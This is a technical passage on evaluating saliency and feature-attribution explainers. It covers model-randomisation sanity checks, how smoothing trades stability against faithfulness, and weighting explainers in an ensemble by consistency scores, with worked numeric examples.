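A digit classifier is poorly suited to the test because the digit is the only thing in the image. A random network's output also depends on the digit, so the correct maps for the trained and random networks may look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the input that would affect a random network's output.

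In one experiment, each image paired a photograph from one group of five classes, such as espresso, with a photograph from another group, such as baboon, and only the first determined the label. The trained network classified about 77% of the images correctly. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network and both photographs for a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so both explainers passed the test. The evidence is example maps rather than scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. Yona and Greenfeld still hold that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that too many explainers meet this condition for it to help anyone choose between them.

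Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give a more general reason why a correct attribution may change little. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. If the output of those layers does not depend on a feature, neither does the output of any network built on top of them, so the feature's correct attribution is zero before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to survive this randomisation. Suppose one group of activations is at least five times as strong as another group of the same size, and both feed into a neuron with random weights. They prove that the weaker group then has at most about a 6% chance of matching the stronger group's contribution when that contribution is positive.

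Many image networks have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its outputs for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original outputs. A faithful explainer should therefore give similar explanations before and after the randomisation.

Their other objection concerns noise. For each patch of two maps A and B, SSIM includes the factor

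$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patch, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. If an explainer returns random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. The test treats low similarity as good, so noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which helps to explain why they did so well. In the 2023 version of the paper, Binder and colleagues warn that tuning an explainer to this test may simply make it noisier.

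Binder and colleagues checked the randomisation test's ranking against a faithfulness test on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They replaced the 30 regions with the highest attributions with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how fast the prediction weakened. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order under randomisation. This makes the randomisation ranking hard to trust, but it doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is more faithful, because blurring regions has its own problems, as they acknowledge. They recommend the randomisation test only for deciding whether randomisation affects an explanation at all.

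### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to fix the randomisation test in two ways. One randomises the layers from the bottom up, and the other compares only the intact network with a fully random one. Both avoid the information that lower layers still carry when only the upper layers have been randomised.

Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages the attributions over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which removes much of the noise that had favoured gradients. Similarity rose most for the gradient and SmoothGrad, so they did worse, and it hardly changed for guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between explainers shrank only a little, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The averaging is slow, and it hides noise that is a real defect if users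 will see the attributions without averaging.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attribution values of each map into bins and computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is low when most values fall into a few bins. The score is the relative increase after full randomisation:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

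Here e and ê are the attributions before and after randomisation, and p_b is the share of values in bin b. If 90% of the original values fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads the values evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is about 3.3. The idea is that a random network's output contains less information, so its explanation should be more disordered.

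This measure can miss a change in the contributions, because a histogram doesn't show which feature has which value. If damage turns the correct contributions (6, 4, −3) into (−6, −4, 3), the new histogram is a mirror image of the old one and has the same entropy. The score is therefore zero, the same as for an explainer that returns (2, 2, −2) before and after the damage.

Under Efficient MPRT, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. Random attributions scored lower than in the original test, as they should, though in some settings they still scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests with MetaQuantus, which checks whether a test's scores stay stable under minor changes and respond to disruptive ones. The revised tests ranked first in all 16 settings, with Efficient MPRT leading in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven.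 The margins were often small, and no test scored above 0.74 out of 1. The explanations from every explainer, including guided backpropagation, changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all the explainers passed if the test is treated as pass-or-fail.

### Current use

Researchers still run the test, usually with some of these corrections. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a measure of fidelity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises layer by layer and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objection, but its rank correlation still uses absolute values. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model, randomises all the weights at once with five seeds. It also compares the explanations for the trained and random models with the input. This is a useful control because two maps can resemble each other by both resembling the input.

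Fully randomising a model can make its output stop responding to the input. When this happened in *GeoXplain* (2026), another study of a weather model, Integrated Gradients and RISE returned nearly constant maps. These maps are correct for a model that ignores its input, but that kind of model also makes the test easy to pass. *GeoXplain* describes passing the test as necessary for a trustworthy attribution but not proof of scientific validity. Sarpong and Commey also call the test necessary but not sufficient.

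Passing the test is necessary for an explanation to be correct only if damaging the model would change the correct attribution by the measure used, and the two-layer lender shows that it may not. A more promising standard would require an explanation to change in proportion to the change in the model. *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a criterion of this kind, centred on the alignment between explanation and model. Tan's masking of weights in Sensitivity Consistency has a similar aim.

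### Steady and responsive

A self-consistency score should therefore reward agreement under harmless changes and penalise it under harmful ones. The simplest way is to subtract one from the other. For the lender's formula, suppose the harmless change is a rerun, the harmful one replaces all the weights with random numbers that average zero, and rank correlation with signs measures agreement. On average, three useless explainers and the correct gradient would score as follows:

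| Explainer | Agreement between reruns | Agreement after damage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (2, 2, −2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New random numbers on every run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random numbers, with the model's weights as the seed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either half of the score alone would give full marks to one of the first two explainers, but the difference between the halves rules out both. The third explainer returns the same numbers on every rerun and for every applicant, but different numbers whenever the weights change. Its numbers are unrelated to how the formula uses income or missed payments, yet neither half of the score can distinguish it from the correct gradient. Only a measure that compares explanations with the model's behaviour can do so. Infidelity is one such measure, and it is zero for the gradient and almost certainly nonzero for the random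 numbers.

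## Smoothing an explanation and what it does to faithfulness

If stable attributions tended to be correct ones, making an explainer more stable should also make it more faithful. Smoothing lets researchers check this directly. It replaces the attribution at an input with a weighted average of the attributions at nearby inputs:

$$\phi_k(x) = \int \phi(z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

Here k(x, z) is the weight given to the neighbour z. SmoothGrad uses the gradient for φ and a bell curve for k, but the same averaging works with any explainer. *NoiseGrad* (2021) adds noise to the network's weights instead and averages the resulting explanations. A combined version adds noise to both the weights and the input.

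The effect of smoothing on faithfulness is hard to predict because it depends on which input changes the explanation is used to predict. Take the function max(x₁, x₂) at (1.00, 0.99). Noise of up to 0.1 on each feature makes x₂ larger than x₁ in 45% of the noisy copies, so smoothing changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0.55, 0.45). When one of the features is set to zero, this lowers the infidelity (the mean squared gap between predicted and actual output changes) from 0.49 to 0.245. But the smoothed gradient is wrong for tiny changes, which the original gradient predicted exactly.

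### How much stability smoothing adds

Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing limits max-sensitivity, the largest change in an attribution within a radius r:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi_k, x, r) \le \int \mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, z, r)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

The smoothed explanation is no more sensitive at x than the original is on average around x. If the original jumps at only a few places, this average is far below its worst-case sensitivity.

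The theorem doesn't guarantee that smoothing lowers max-sensitivity at every input. The gradient of ReLU(x) is 1 near x = 0.3, so its max-sensitivity there is zero for r = 0.1. Averaging the gradient over a window of ±0.5 includes some points below zero, where the gradient is 0. The smoothed gradient is 0.8 at x = 0.3 and 0.7 at x = 0.2, so the max-sensitivity at x = 0.3 rises to 0.1. Smoothing spreads a jump in the gradient over the surrounding inputs, which reduces max-sensitivity where it was highest but slightly increases it at some inputs where it was low.

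### A condition under which faithfulness improves too

Yeh and colleagues' other theorem concerns infidelity. Write Δ_I(x) = f(x) − f(x − I) for the drop in output when someone subtracts the change I from the input. The theorem says

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

where, with the neighbour z drawn according to k,

$$C_1 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(\Delta_I(z) - \Delta_I(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(I^\top\phi(z) - \Delta_I(x))^2\big]}, \qquad C_2 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(\mathbb{E}_z[I^\top\phi(z) - \Delta_I(x)])^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(I^\top\phi(z) - \Delta_I(x))^2\big]}$$

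Both denominators measure how badly the neighbours' attributions predict the output drop at x. C₁ is small if the model responds in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood, so that most of this error comes from the explainer. C₂ is never above 1, and it is small if some neighbours' attributions overestimate the drop and others underestimate it, because those errors cancel in the average. So smoothing should help when the explainer is more erratic than the model and its errors tend to cancel.

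The theorem's printed condition, C₁ ≤ 1/√2 (about 0.71), is too weak. The denominator, 1 − 2√C₁, is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4. At C₁ = 0.5 it is −0.41, which makes the upper limit on infidelity negative, even though infidelity is an average of squares and can't be negative. Applying the triangle inequality to the root mean squared errors in the proof fixes this by replacing the denominator with (1 − √C₁)², which is positive for any C₁ below 1.

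Even a valid bound shows an improvement only if the whole factor is below 1. For example, when C₁ = 0.04, the original version requires C₂ to be below 0.6. The bound also uses the average infidelity around x rather than the infidelity at x, although Yeh and colleagues say the two are usually very close.

### What happened on real images

They tested this by averaging each explanation over 200 noisy copies of an image, with every pixel shifted by up to 0.2. The table shows some of their results, averaged over 50 images, for local attributions and for global ones, which are multiplied by the input.

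| Explainer and data | Max-sensitivity, before → after | Infidelity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, handwritten digits, local | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Integrated Gradients, handwritten digits, local | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| Gradient, CIFAR-10, global | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Gradient, ImageNet, global | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation, ImageNet, global | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

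Smoothing never made either measure worse in these experiments, which is good evidence that an explanation can become more stable without becoming less faithful. Yeh and colleagues say that smoothing improved both measures for every explainer and dataset, but that isn't quite true to two decimal places.

These results are much weaker evidence that stability indicates faithfulness, because the gains in one are barely related to the gains in the other. On the digits, both stability and faithfulness improved greatly. On ImageNet, max-sensitivity fell by half or more but infidelity barely changed, while on CIFAR-10 the gradient became somewhat more faithful without becoming any more stable. The explainer that Yeh and colleagues built to minimise infidelity on ImageNet had the lowest infidelity in the comparison, 0.04, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33, so ranking by stability would have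 put it last.

As the smoothing radius on the digits increased from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling. Infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, so beyond some point more smoothing made the explanation more stable but less faithful.

### A user study with a known answer

In a separate experiment, Yeh and colleagues knew roughly which part of the input mattered. Each input had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption, then checked this by giving each model only one half. Sixteen people saw explanations and had to say which half the model was using.

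| Explanation | Infidelity | Users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Explanation that minimises infidelity | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Each person judged two models with each of the four explanations, for a total of 32 answers per explanation, so the accuracies of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.53 correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct answers. Smoothing reduced the infidelity by about a third and increased the number of correct answers by one.

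The result for the last explanation is large enough to take seriously, but the test favoured that explanation because its infidelity was defined by removing the left or right half of the input, and users were asked which half mattered. The study therefore supports measuring faithfulness with changes to the input that match the user's question, but it gives no real support for smoothing as a way to help users find what a model relies on.

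### A proof of the opposite

Tan and Tian (2023) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*. They prove that smoothing makes the explanations of a non-robust model strictly more robust, but that with SmoothGrad an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. Their experiments on six explainers and four network architectures agreed with the theory. A review of explanation properties by Subhash and colleagues cites work on both sides.

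The theorems are compatible because they use different measures of faithfulness. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that if the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean, Tan and Tian's measure amounts to closeness to the model's gradient at the input. The plain gradient is perfect by that measure, so smoothing can only leave its score unchanged or worsen it. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity compares the attribution with how the model responds to input changes that can be large, and the plain gradient may describe those responses poorly.

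The difference shows up in a model with a single feature, f(x) = sin x + 0.1 sin 10x, which is a broad wave with a ripple one tenth as high. The ripple hardly affects the output, but it is steep. The gradient at x = 0 is 2, and the ripple supplies half of it. Suppose a user wants to know what happens if the feature moves by π/10 (about 0.31) in either direction. The output moves by almost the same amount, so the best attribution is about 0.98. Suppose also that SmoothGrad adds uniform noise of up to s.

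| Noise s | Smoothed gradient at 0 | Max-sensitivity, r = 0.31 | Infidelity for changes of ±0.31 | Distance from the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 0.102 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.84 | 1.73 | 0.072 | 0.16 |
| 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 1.57 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 1.36 |
| 3.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 | 2.00 |
| 4.71 | −0.21 | 0.01 | 0.141 | 2.21 |

A little smoothing averages out the ripple and makes the attribution both steadier and more accurate for this user, but a lot of smoothing averages out the wave as well. At s = 3.14 the attribution is zero at every input, so it is perfectly stable but useless. At s = 4.71 it has the wrong sign and a higher infidelity than the plain gradient. The last column is the relevant one for a user asking about tiny changes, and it shows that any amount of smoothing makes the attribution worse for that user.

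It is no accident that the infidelity reaches zero when the noise and the user's changes have the same size. The average gradient between x − 0.31 and x + 0.31 is exactly the slope of the line joining the outputs at those two points. Someone choosing a noise level for SmoothGrad is in effect choosing the size of change that the explanation describes. (Yeh and colleagues rescale each attribution by the best constant before computing infidelity. With one feature, that would make any nonzero number perfect, so the table leaves out the rescaling.)

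In Yeh and colleagues' toy example, even extreme smoothing gives a correct explanation. The example is a function of two features whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow bands. At (20, 11.9), the gradient attributes the output entirely to the first feature, although raising the second from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Smoothing over a very large region gives about (0.5, 0.5) everywhere. This explanation is constant, but it matches the function over large distances, where the output behaves like the average of the two features.

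### Smoothing across retrained models

Smoothing can also make explanations more consistent between models. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study how much an explanation changes when someone replaces one training example and retrains. They prove an upper limit on this change that shrinks as SmoothGrad's noise level σ grows. They also limit how far the smoothed map can be from the plain gradient:

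$$\text{distance} \le \Lambda\, \sigma \sqrt{m}$$

Here m is the number of input features and Λ depends on the size of the network's weights.

A rising upper bound doesn't prove that the distance itself rises. For example, the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so smoothing doesn't change it at any σ. The evidence for a trade-off in real networks therefore comes from Ye and Farnia's experiments, in which more smoothing made maps more similar across training runs but less similar to the plain gradient. In one example, they trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet, and the smoothed maps for the same test image were considerably more alike than the plain ones.

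They suggest smoothing less to debug a particular network and more to learn about the data. By "fidelity" they mean closeness to the unsmoothed map, so smoothing can lower fidelity in their sense while raising it by Yeh and colleagues' measure.

### An exact explanation of a different model

Averaging gradients gives the same result as averaging the model's outputs and then taking the gradient. SmoothGrad is therefore the exact gradient of a surrogate model whose output at x is the average of the original model's outputs around x. In the ripple example with s = 3.14, the surrogate returns zero for every input, so an attribution of zero is entirely faithful to it.

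Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to measure what gets lost. They treat an explanation of an image as a signal and split it into spatial frequencies. Fine speckle has high frequencies and broad patches have low ones. If S(ω) is the explanation's power at frequency ω, its expected frequency is

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

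They define the explanation gap as the difference in expected frequency between the original model's explanation and the surrogate's. They also argue theoretically that, for images, speckle in the gradient reflects sharp changes in the network's function. On this account, the speckle that SmoothGrad removes is evidence that the network responds abruptly to small details, sometimes to single pixels, rather than noise in the usual sense. Someone auditing the network might want to know about these responses.

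The explanation gap captures only part of unfaithfulness. Two maps that highlight opposite corners of a photograph could have the same expected frequency, which would make the gap zero. The gap is better suited to measuring how much detail a method has removed than to checking whether the remaining attributions are right.

If the speckle comes from the network, one way to smooth the explanation while keeping it faithful is to change the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced its ReLU units with smoothed versions before training. In four experiments on three image datasets, smoother units lowered the expected frequency of the plain gradient on average. Yeh and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist adversarial noise, which reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity and also its infidelity, from 2.42 to 0.36. Infidelity depends on how much the output changes, so some of that drop may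 come from a less responsive network rather than a better explanation. Tan and Tian make the more general claim that a robust model gives robust explanations without extra work.

Yeh and colleagues mention the simpler option of also averaging the model's predictions over noisy inputs. This averaged surrogate then makes the decisions, and SmoothGrad describes it exactly.

### Faithfulness tested with and without noise

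Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, smooth with medians instead of means, so that a few extreme values have less influence. Their method, MeTFA, works as follows:

1. Make several noisy copies of the input, ten by default, and explain each one.
2. For every feature, sort its scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find a 95% confidence interval for the median score.
4. Average only the scores inside the interval. With ten copies, the published formula keeps the second-lowest to the eighth-lowest.

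The median can give a different explanation from the mean. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1.00, 0.99) with noise of up to 0.1, SmoothGrad approaches (0.55, 0.45) as the number of noisy copies grows. The median approaches (1, 0) because x₁ is larger than x₂ in most copies.

On 100 ImageNet photographs, MeTFA cut the average standard deviation of RISE's scores under noise from 0.116 to about 0.05. Smoothing with random pixel noise also made the explanations more stable under changes in brightness, so the noise used for smoothing didn't have to match the noise used for testing.

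Gan and colleagues then measured faithfulness in two ways. First, they computed the usual insertion and deletion curves on the original image, and MeTFA affected faithfulness slightly. Then they computed a "robust" version by keeping the explanation fixed and averaging the same curves over ten noisy copies of the image. MeTFA clearly improved the explanations on this second measure, so whether smoothing helps depends on whether the test includes noise.

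This is expected, since a map that summarises a neighbourhood should do better when the test covers that neighbourhood. The robust version of the test is right for a user who wants an explanation that also applies to slightly different photographs, but it doesn't show that MeTFA found a truer explanation of the original photograph. The pattern didn't hold for LEMNA, an explainer for text models, where MeTFA improved the ordinary faithfulness scores too.

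### Choosing the balance directly

Tadesse and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's noise level is a poor control for the balance between faithfulness and robustness, because turning it up can change both in unexpected ways. They propose optimising the attributions themselves. In its simplest form, with one attribution E(x) per input, the method minimises

$$\sum_{x} \|E(x) - \nabla f(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs } x, x'} s(x, x')\, \|E(x) - E(x')\|^2$$

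where s(x, x′) says how similar two inputs are and the user sets λ. The full version can also reward simple attributions or ones that vary smoothly across an image.

For the function max(x₁, x₂), two similar inputs on either side of the line x₁ = x₂ have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). With s = 1, setting λ = 0 leaves the attributions equal to these gradients. At λ = 0.5 they become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and both approach (0.5, 0.5) as λ grows. Unless the model is linear, no explanation is best on every property at once.

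This makes the trade-off between faithfulness and robustness explicit, which is an improvement on a noise level whose effect nobody can predict. But the optimisation doesn't determine the right λ. Tadesse and colleagues say that depends on the task, citing user studies in which faithful explanations helped people audit a model for compliance and robust ones helped them answer what-if questions. The first term above again measures faithfulness as closeness to the gradient, so a user who cares about larger changes to the input would need a different term.

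### Steadier attributions without averaging over copies

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (ERIG) builds the smoothing into the explainer. Like Integrated Gradients, ERIG moves from a baseline to the input in small steps. At each step it divides the change in output among the features, giving feature i the share

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

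where g_i is the gradient and τ is a temperature. A low temperature gives nearly everything to the features with the steepest gradients, and a high one divides the change almost equally. The paper splits the movement of an attribution into a part due to the model's response and a part due to shifting shares, and proves that the limit on the latter shrinks in proportion to 1/τ.

On six ImageNet networks, ERIG was far more stable than the five other explainers tested. For ResNet-101, its max-sensitivity was 0.000086, less than a hundredth of the next best explainer's 0.0100, but this version of max-sensitivity doesn't adjust for the size of the attributions. On relative input stability, which adjusts for size, ERIG's advantage was about twelvefold (1.07 against 12.5).

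ERIG's large gain in stability came with almost no gain in faithfulness, at least as measured by the order of the pixels. Its average lead over the strongest competitor was 0.44% across insertion, deletion and a related accuracy curve. As in Yeh and colleagues' experiment with the smoothing radius, faithfulness was best at a middle setting, here around τ = 3.

On all six networks in the same experiments, SmoothGrad had a lower max-sensitivity than Integrated Gradients but the worst insertion score of any explainer. Its maps also overlapped better with the outlines of the objects than those of Integrated Gradients did on every network, so a person comparing the maps by eye might well have preferred SmoothGrad's.

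Ranking tests cannot detect one limitation of ERIG. Its shares are never negative, so at each step every feature gets credit with the same sign. For the lender's applicant, with a baseline of zeros and τ = 3, ERIG divides the score of 7 into about 1.1 for income, 0.4 for years in the job and 5.6 for the missed payment. These numbers correctly rank the features by how steeply the score depends on them. But the missed payment lowered the score by 3, and an applicant who read the numbers as contributions would conclude that it had helped.

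## Turning consistency scores into ensemble weights

Smoothing averages one explainer's attributions over many versions of an input. A developer can also run several explainers on the same input and average their attributions, but then has to decide how much each explainer should count. Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa (2021), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations*, derive the weights from quality scores. Their procedure has four steps:

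1. Score each explainer for consistency, stability and the area under a loss curve.
2. Add up the three scores, with weights the user chooses, to get an ensemble score.
3. Rescale the attributions, because different explainers use different scales.
4. Average the rescaled attributions, weighting each explainer by its ensemble score.

Two of the three scores measure self-consistency, so the merged explanation leans towards whichever explainer agrees with itself most.

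The scores come from InXAI, which the *Software* page of its developers' research group, GEIST, describes as a Python library for evaluating, comparing and analysing explainers. InXAI works with any explainer that returns a number for each feature. To include a rule-based explainer such as Anchors, the user has to write a conversion that gives features in the rule a 1 and all others a 0.

### The three scores for tabular data

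The consistency score is the usual conversion of a distance, 1/(1 + d). With φ⁽ᵃ⁾ as the attribution under model a,

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \max_{a,b}\|\phi^{(a)} - \phi^{(b)}\|_2}$$

so the two models that disagree most determine the score. Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of Explainable AI Methods in Asset Failure Prediction*, reuse the formula and point out that it depends on how large the attributions are. For example, (6, 4, −3) and (5, 4, −3) are 1 apart and have a consistency of 0.5. If the lender divided all its scores by ten, the consistency would rise to 0.91 with no change in how well the models agree. Unless someone rescales the attributions first, an explainer that works in smaller numbers therefore has an advantage.

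Consistency is also an odd reason to give an explainer more weight, as the copied income columns show. Bobek and colleagues themselves say that consistency depends more on the models than on the explanation mechanism, and the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* calls high consistency undesirable in cases like the copied columns.

For stability, Bobek and colleagues modify the local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. They compare the input x with each real data point x′ less than ε away:

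$$\hat L = \max_{\|x - x'\| < \epsilon} \frac{\|x - x'\|_2}{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 + 1}$$

The maximum of the original fraction comes from the worst neighbour. Inverting the fraction makes higher values better, as a weight requires, but the maximum then comes from the best neighbour. Suppose an input has two neighbours, each 0.1 away. The attribution stays the same for one and changes by 4 for the other, so the ratios are 0.1 and 0.02 and the score is 0.1. The score would be the same if the attribution had not changed for either neighbour.

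Replacing the maximum with a minimum would not be enough, because the ratio is also small for any neighbour that is very close. The ratio also can't exceed ε, because its denominator is at least 1, so with ε = 0.1 stability could add at most 0.1 to a sum in which consistency can add 1. A better repair is to compute the original worst-case ratio and convert it into a score, such as 1/(1 + ratio). Jakubowski and colleagues, two of whom were among the 2021 paper's three authors, print the fraction the usual way up and treat lower values as better.

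The loss curve is the only one of the three measures that checks attributions against the model's behaviour. The experimenter perturbs the features increasingly strongly, always perturbing those with the smallest attributions the most, and records how far the model's accuracy falls. If the attributions are right, the strongest perturbations affect features the model hardly uses, so accuracy should fall only slightly and the area under the curve should be small. For example, if accuracy falls by 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20 at four evenly spaced levels of perturbation, the trapezoidal rule gives an area of about 0.06. An explainer with the wrong ranking might produce losses of 0, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, and an area of 0.20.

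### From scores to one attribution

The ensemble score of explainer k is a weighted sum of its scores M, and the merged attribution is an average weighted by the ensemble scores:

$$ES_k = \sum_m w_m M_{k,m}, \qquad \phi_{\text{ens}} = \frac{\sum_k ES_k\,\gamma_k\,\phi_k}{\sum_k ES_k}$$

Here the w's are the user's weights for the three scores, and γ_k rescales explainer k's attributions.

Taken literally, this sum rewards explainers for a large loss area. The explainer with the wrong ranking would gain 0.20 times the weight of that score, and the good one only 0.06 times. Subtracting each area from 1 first would fix this, giving 0.80 and 0.94. Bobek and colleagues don't mention such a step, but their software may have included one, since the merged explanation's loss area shrank when they gave that score most of the weight. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa later wrote in *Visual Explanations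 and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models* (2024) that a lower area is better when the method perturbs unimportant features most, and a higher one when it perturbs important features most.

The rescaling for tabular data is also a problem. It subtracts the smallest value in an explainer's whole table of attributions and divides by the range:

$$\phi' = \frac{\phi - \min\phi}{\max\phi - \min\phi}$$

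If the table held only the lender's one applicant, (6, 4, −3) would become (1, 0.78, 0). The missed payment, which lowered the score by 3, would then seem to have had no effect, while a feature that had no effect would get 0.33. Jakubowski and colleagues stress that zero must not shift during scaling. They divide by the 95th percentile of the attributions' absolute values, which keeps zero at zero and preserves every sign.

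### The version for images

For images, Bobek and colleagues define both self-consistency scores differently. They divide the image into S regions, map the attributions to the range from 0 to 1, and measure the similarity of two attributions by

$$\mathrm{Sim}(\phi, \phi') = 1 - \frac{\|\phi - \phi'\|_1}{S}$$

where the numerator adds up the absolute differences over all regions. Stability is the average similarity between the attribution for an image and those for slightly changed copies of it. Consistency is the average similarity between the attribution under one model and those under n other models:

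$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x' \in N}\mathrm{Sim}\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big), \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{Sim}\big(\phi^{(0)}, \phi^{(k)}\big)$$

The ensemble score gives the two equal weight and leaves out the loss area. The method divides each explainer's attributions by their largest absolute value before merging them, so zero attributions stay at zero.

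These formulas avoid the problems of the tabular ones. They use an average, which cannot pick out the best neighbour, and both scores run from 0 to 1, with higher being better. This makes them a fairer test of whether the idea itself is flawed.

### How a constant explainer outweighs a correct one

Suppose the developer wants to merge two explainers for an image with three regions. Explainer A ignores both the model and the image. Explainer B is always correct. Its attributions change a little between noisy copies of the image because the model's behaviour does, and they change a lot for a second model, which relies mainly on the second region.

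| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | (0.0, 0.5, 1.0) | (1.0, 0.2, 0.0) |
| First noisy copy | (0.0, 0.5, 1.0) | (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Second noisy copy | (0.0, 0.5, 1.0) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Original image, second model | (0.0, 0.5, 1.0) | (0.4, 0.8, 0.1) |
| Stability | 1 | 0.883 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.567 |
| Ensemble score | 1 | 0.725 |
| Weight in the merged attribution | 0.58 | 0.42 |

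B's attribution for the first noisy copy differs from its original one by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the similarity is 1 − 0.4/3 = 0.867. The similarity for the second copy is 0.9, and the average is 0.883. Under the second model, the differences add up to 1.3, so the consistency is 0.567.

Both explainers already have a largest value of 1, so rescaling changes nothing. The merged attribution is

$$0.58 \times (0.0,\ 0.5,\ 1.0) + 0.42 \times (1.0,\ 0.2,\ 0.0) = (0.42,\ 0.37,\ 0.58)$$

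The merged attribution ranks the third region first, although the model did not use it. A plain average would have been (0.50, 0.35, 0.50), with the first and third regions tied. The merged attribution is also further from the correct one than the plain average is (0.84 against 0.72), so in this case weighting by the scores is worse than not using them.

Changing B's numbers would not give it more weight than A. A constant explainer always has the highest possible ensemble score, so it gets at least as much weight as any other explainer. Bobek and colleagues also suggest using the ensemble score as a measure of confidence in an explanation, which would give A's explanations a confidence of 1.

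Nobody would knowingly add A to an ensemble, but the same arithmetic gives more weight to any explainer whose attributions depend too little on the model, such as one that multiplies weak gradients by the input. A developer may not know which candidates have this flaw.

### The tests on toy data and faces

Bobek and colleagues first merged LIME and SHAP on an artificial dataset with two classifiers. They gave one of the three scores a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, then repeated this for the other two scores.

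Emphasising consistency made the merged explanations more consistent. Emphasising the loss area reduced it only a little, because LIME and SHAP both already did well on that measure. Emphasising stability worked less well. Some explanations became more stable than SHAP's, but overall stability stayed about the same or got worse. Each result was measured by one of the scores used to set the weights, and there were no known correct attributions to compare against, so the experiment could show only whether the weighting improved those scores.

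The result for stability was disappointing because, as Bobek and colleagues acknowledge, the weights can change from one input to the next, so combining stable explanations doesn't guarantee a stable result. Suppose one explainer returns (1, 0) for two neighbouring inputs and another returns (0, 1) for both, but their weights change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6. The merged attribution then moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), although neither explainer's attribution moved. With the same weights everywhere, the merged attribution could never move more than the weighted average of the explainers' own movements. Bobek and colleagues planned to use an optimiser to choose weights that work across the whole dataset.

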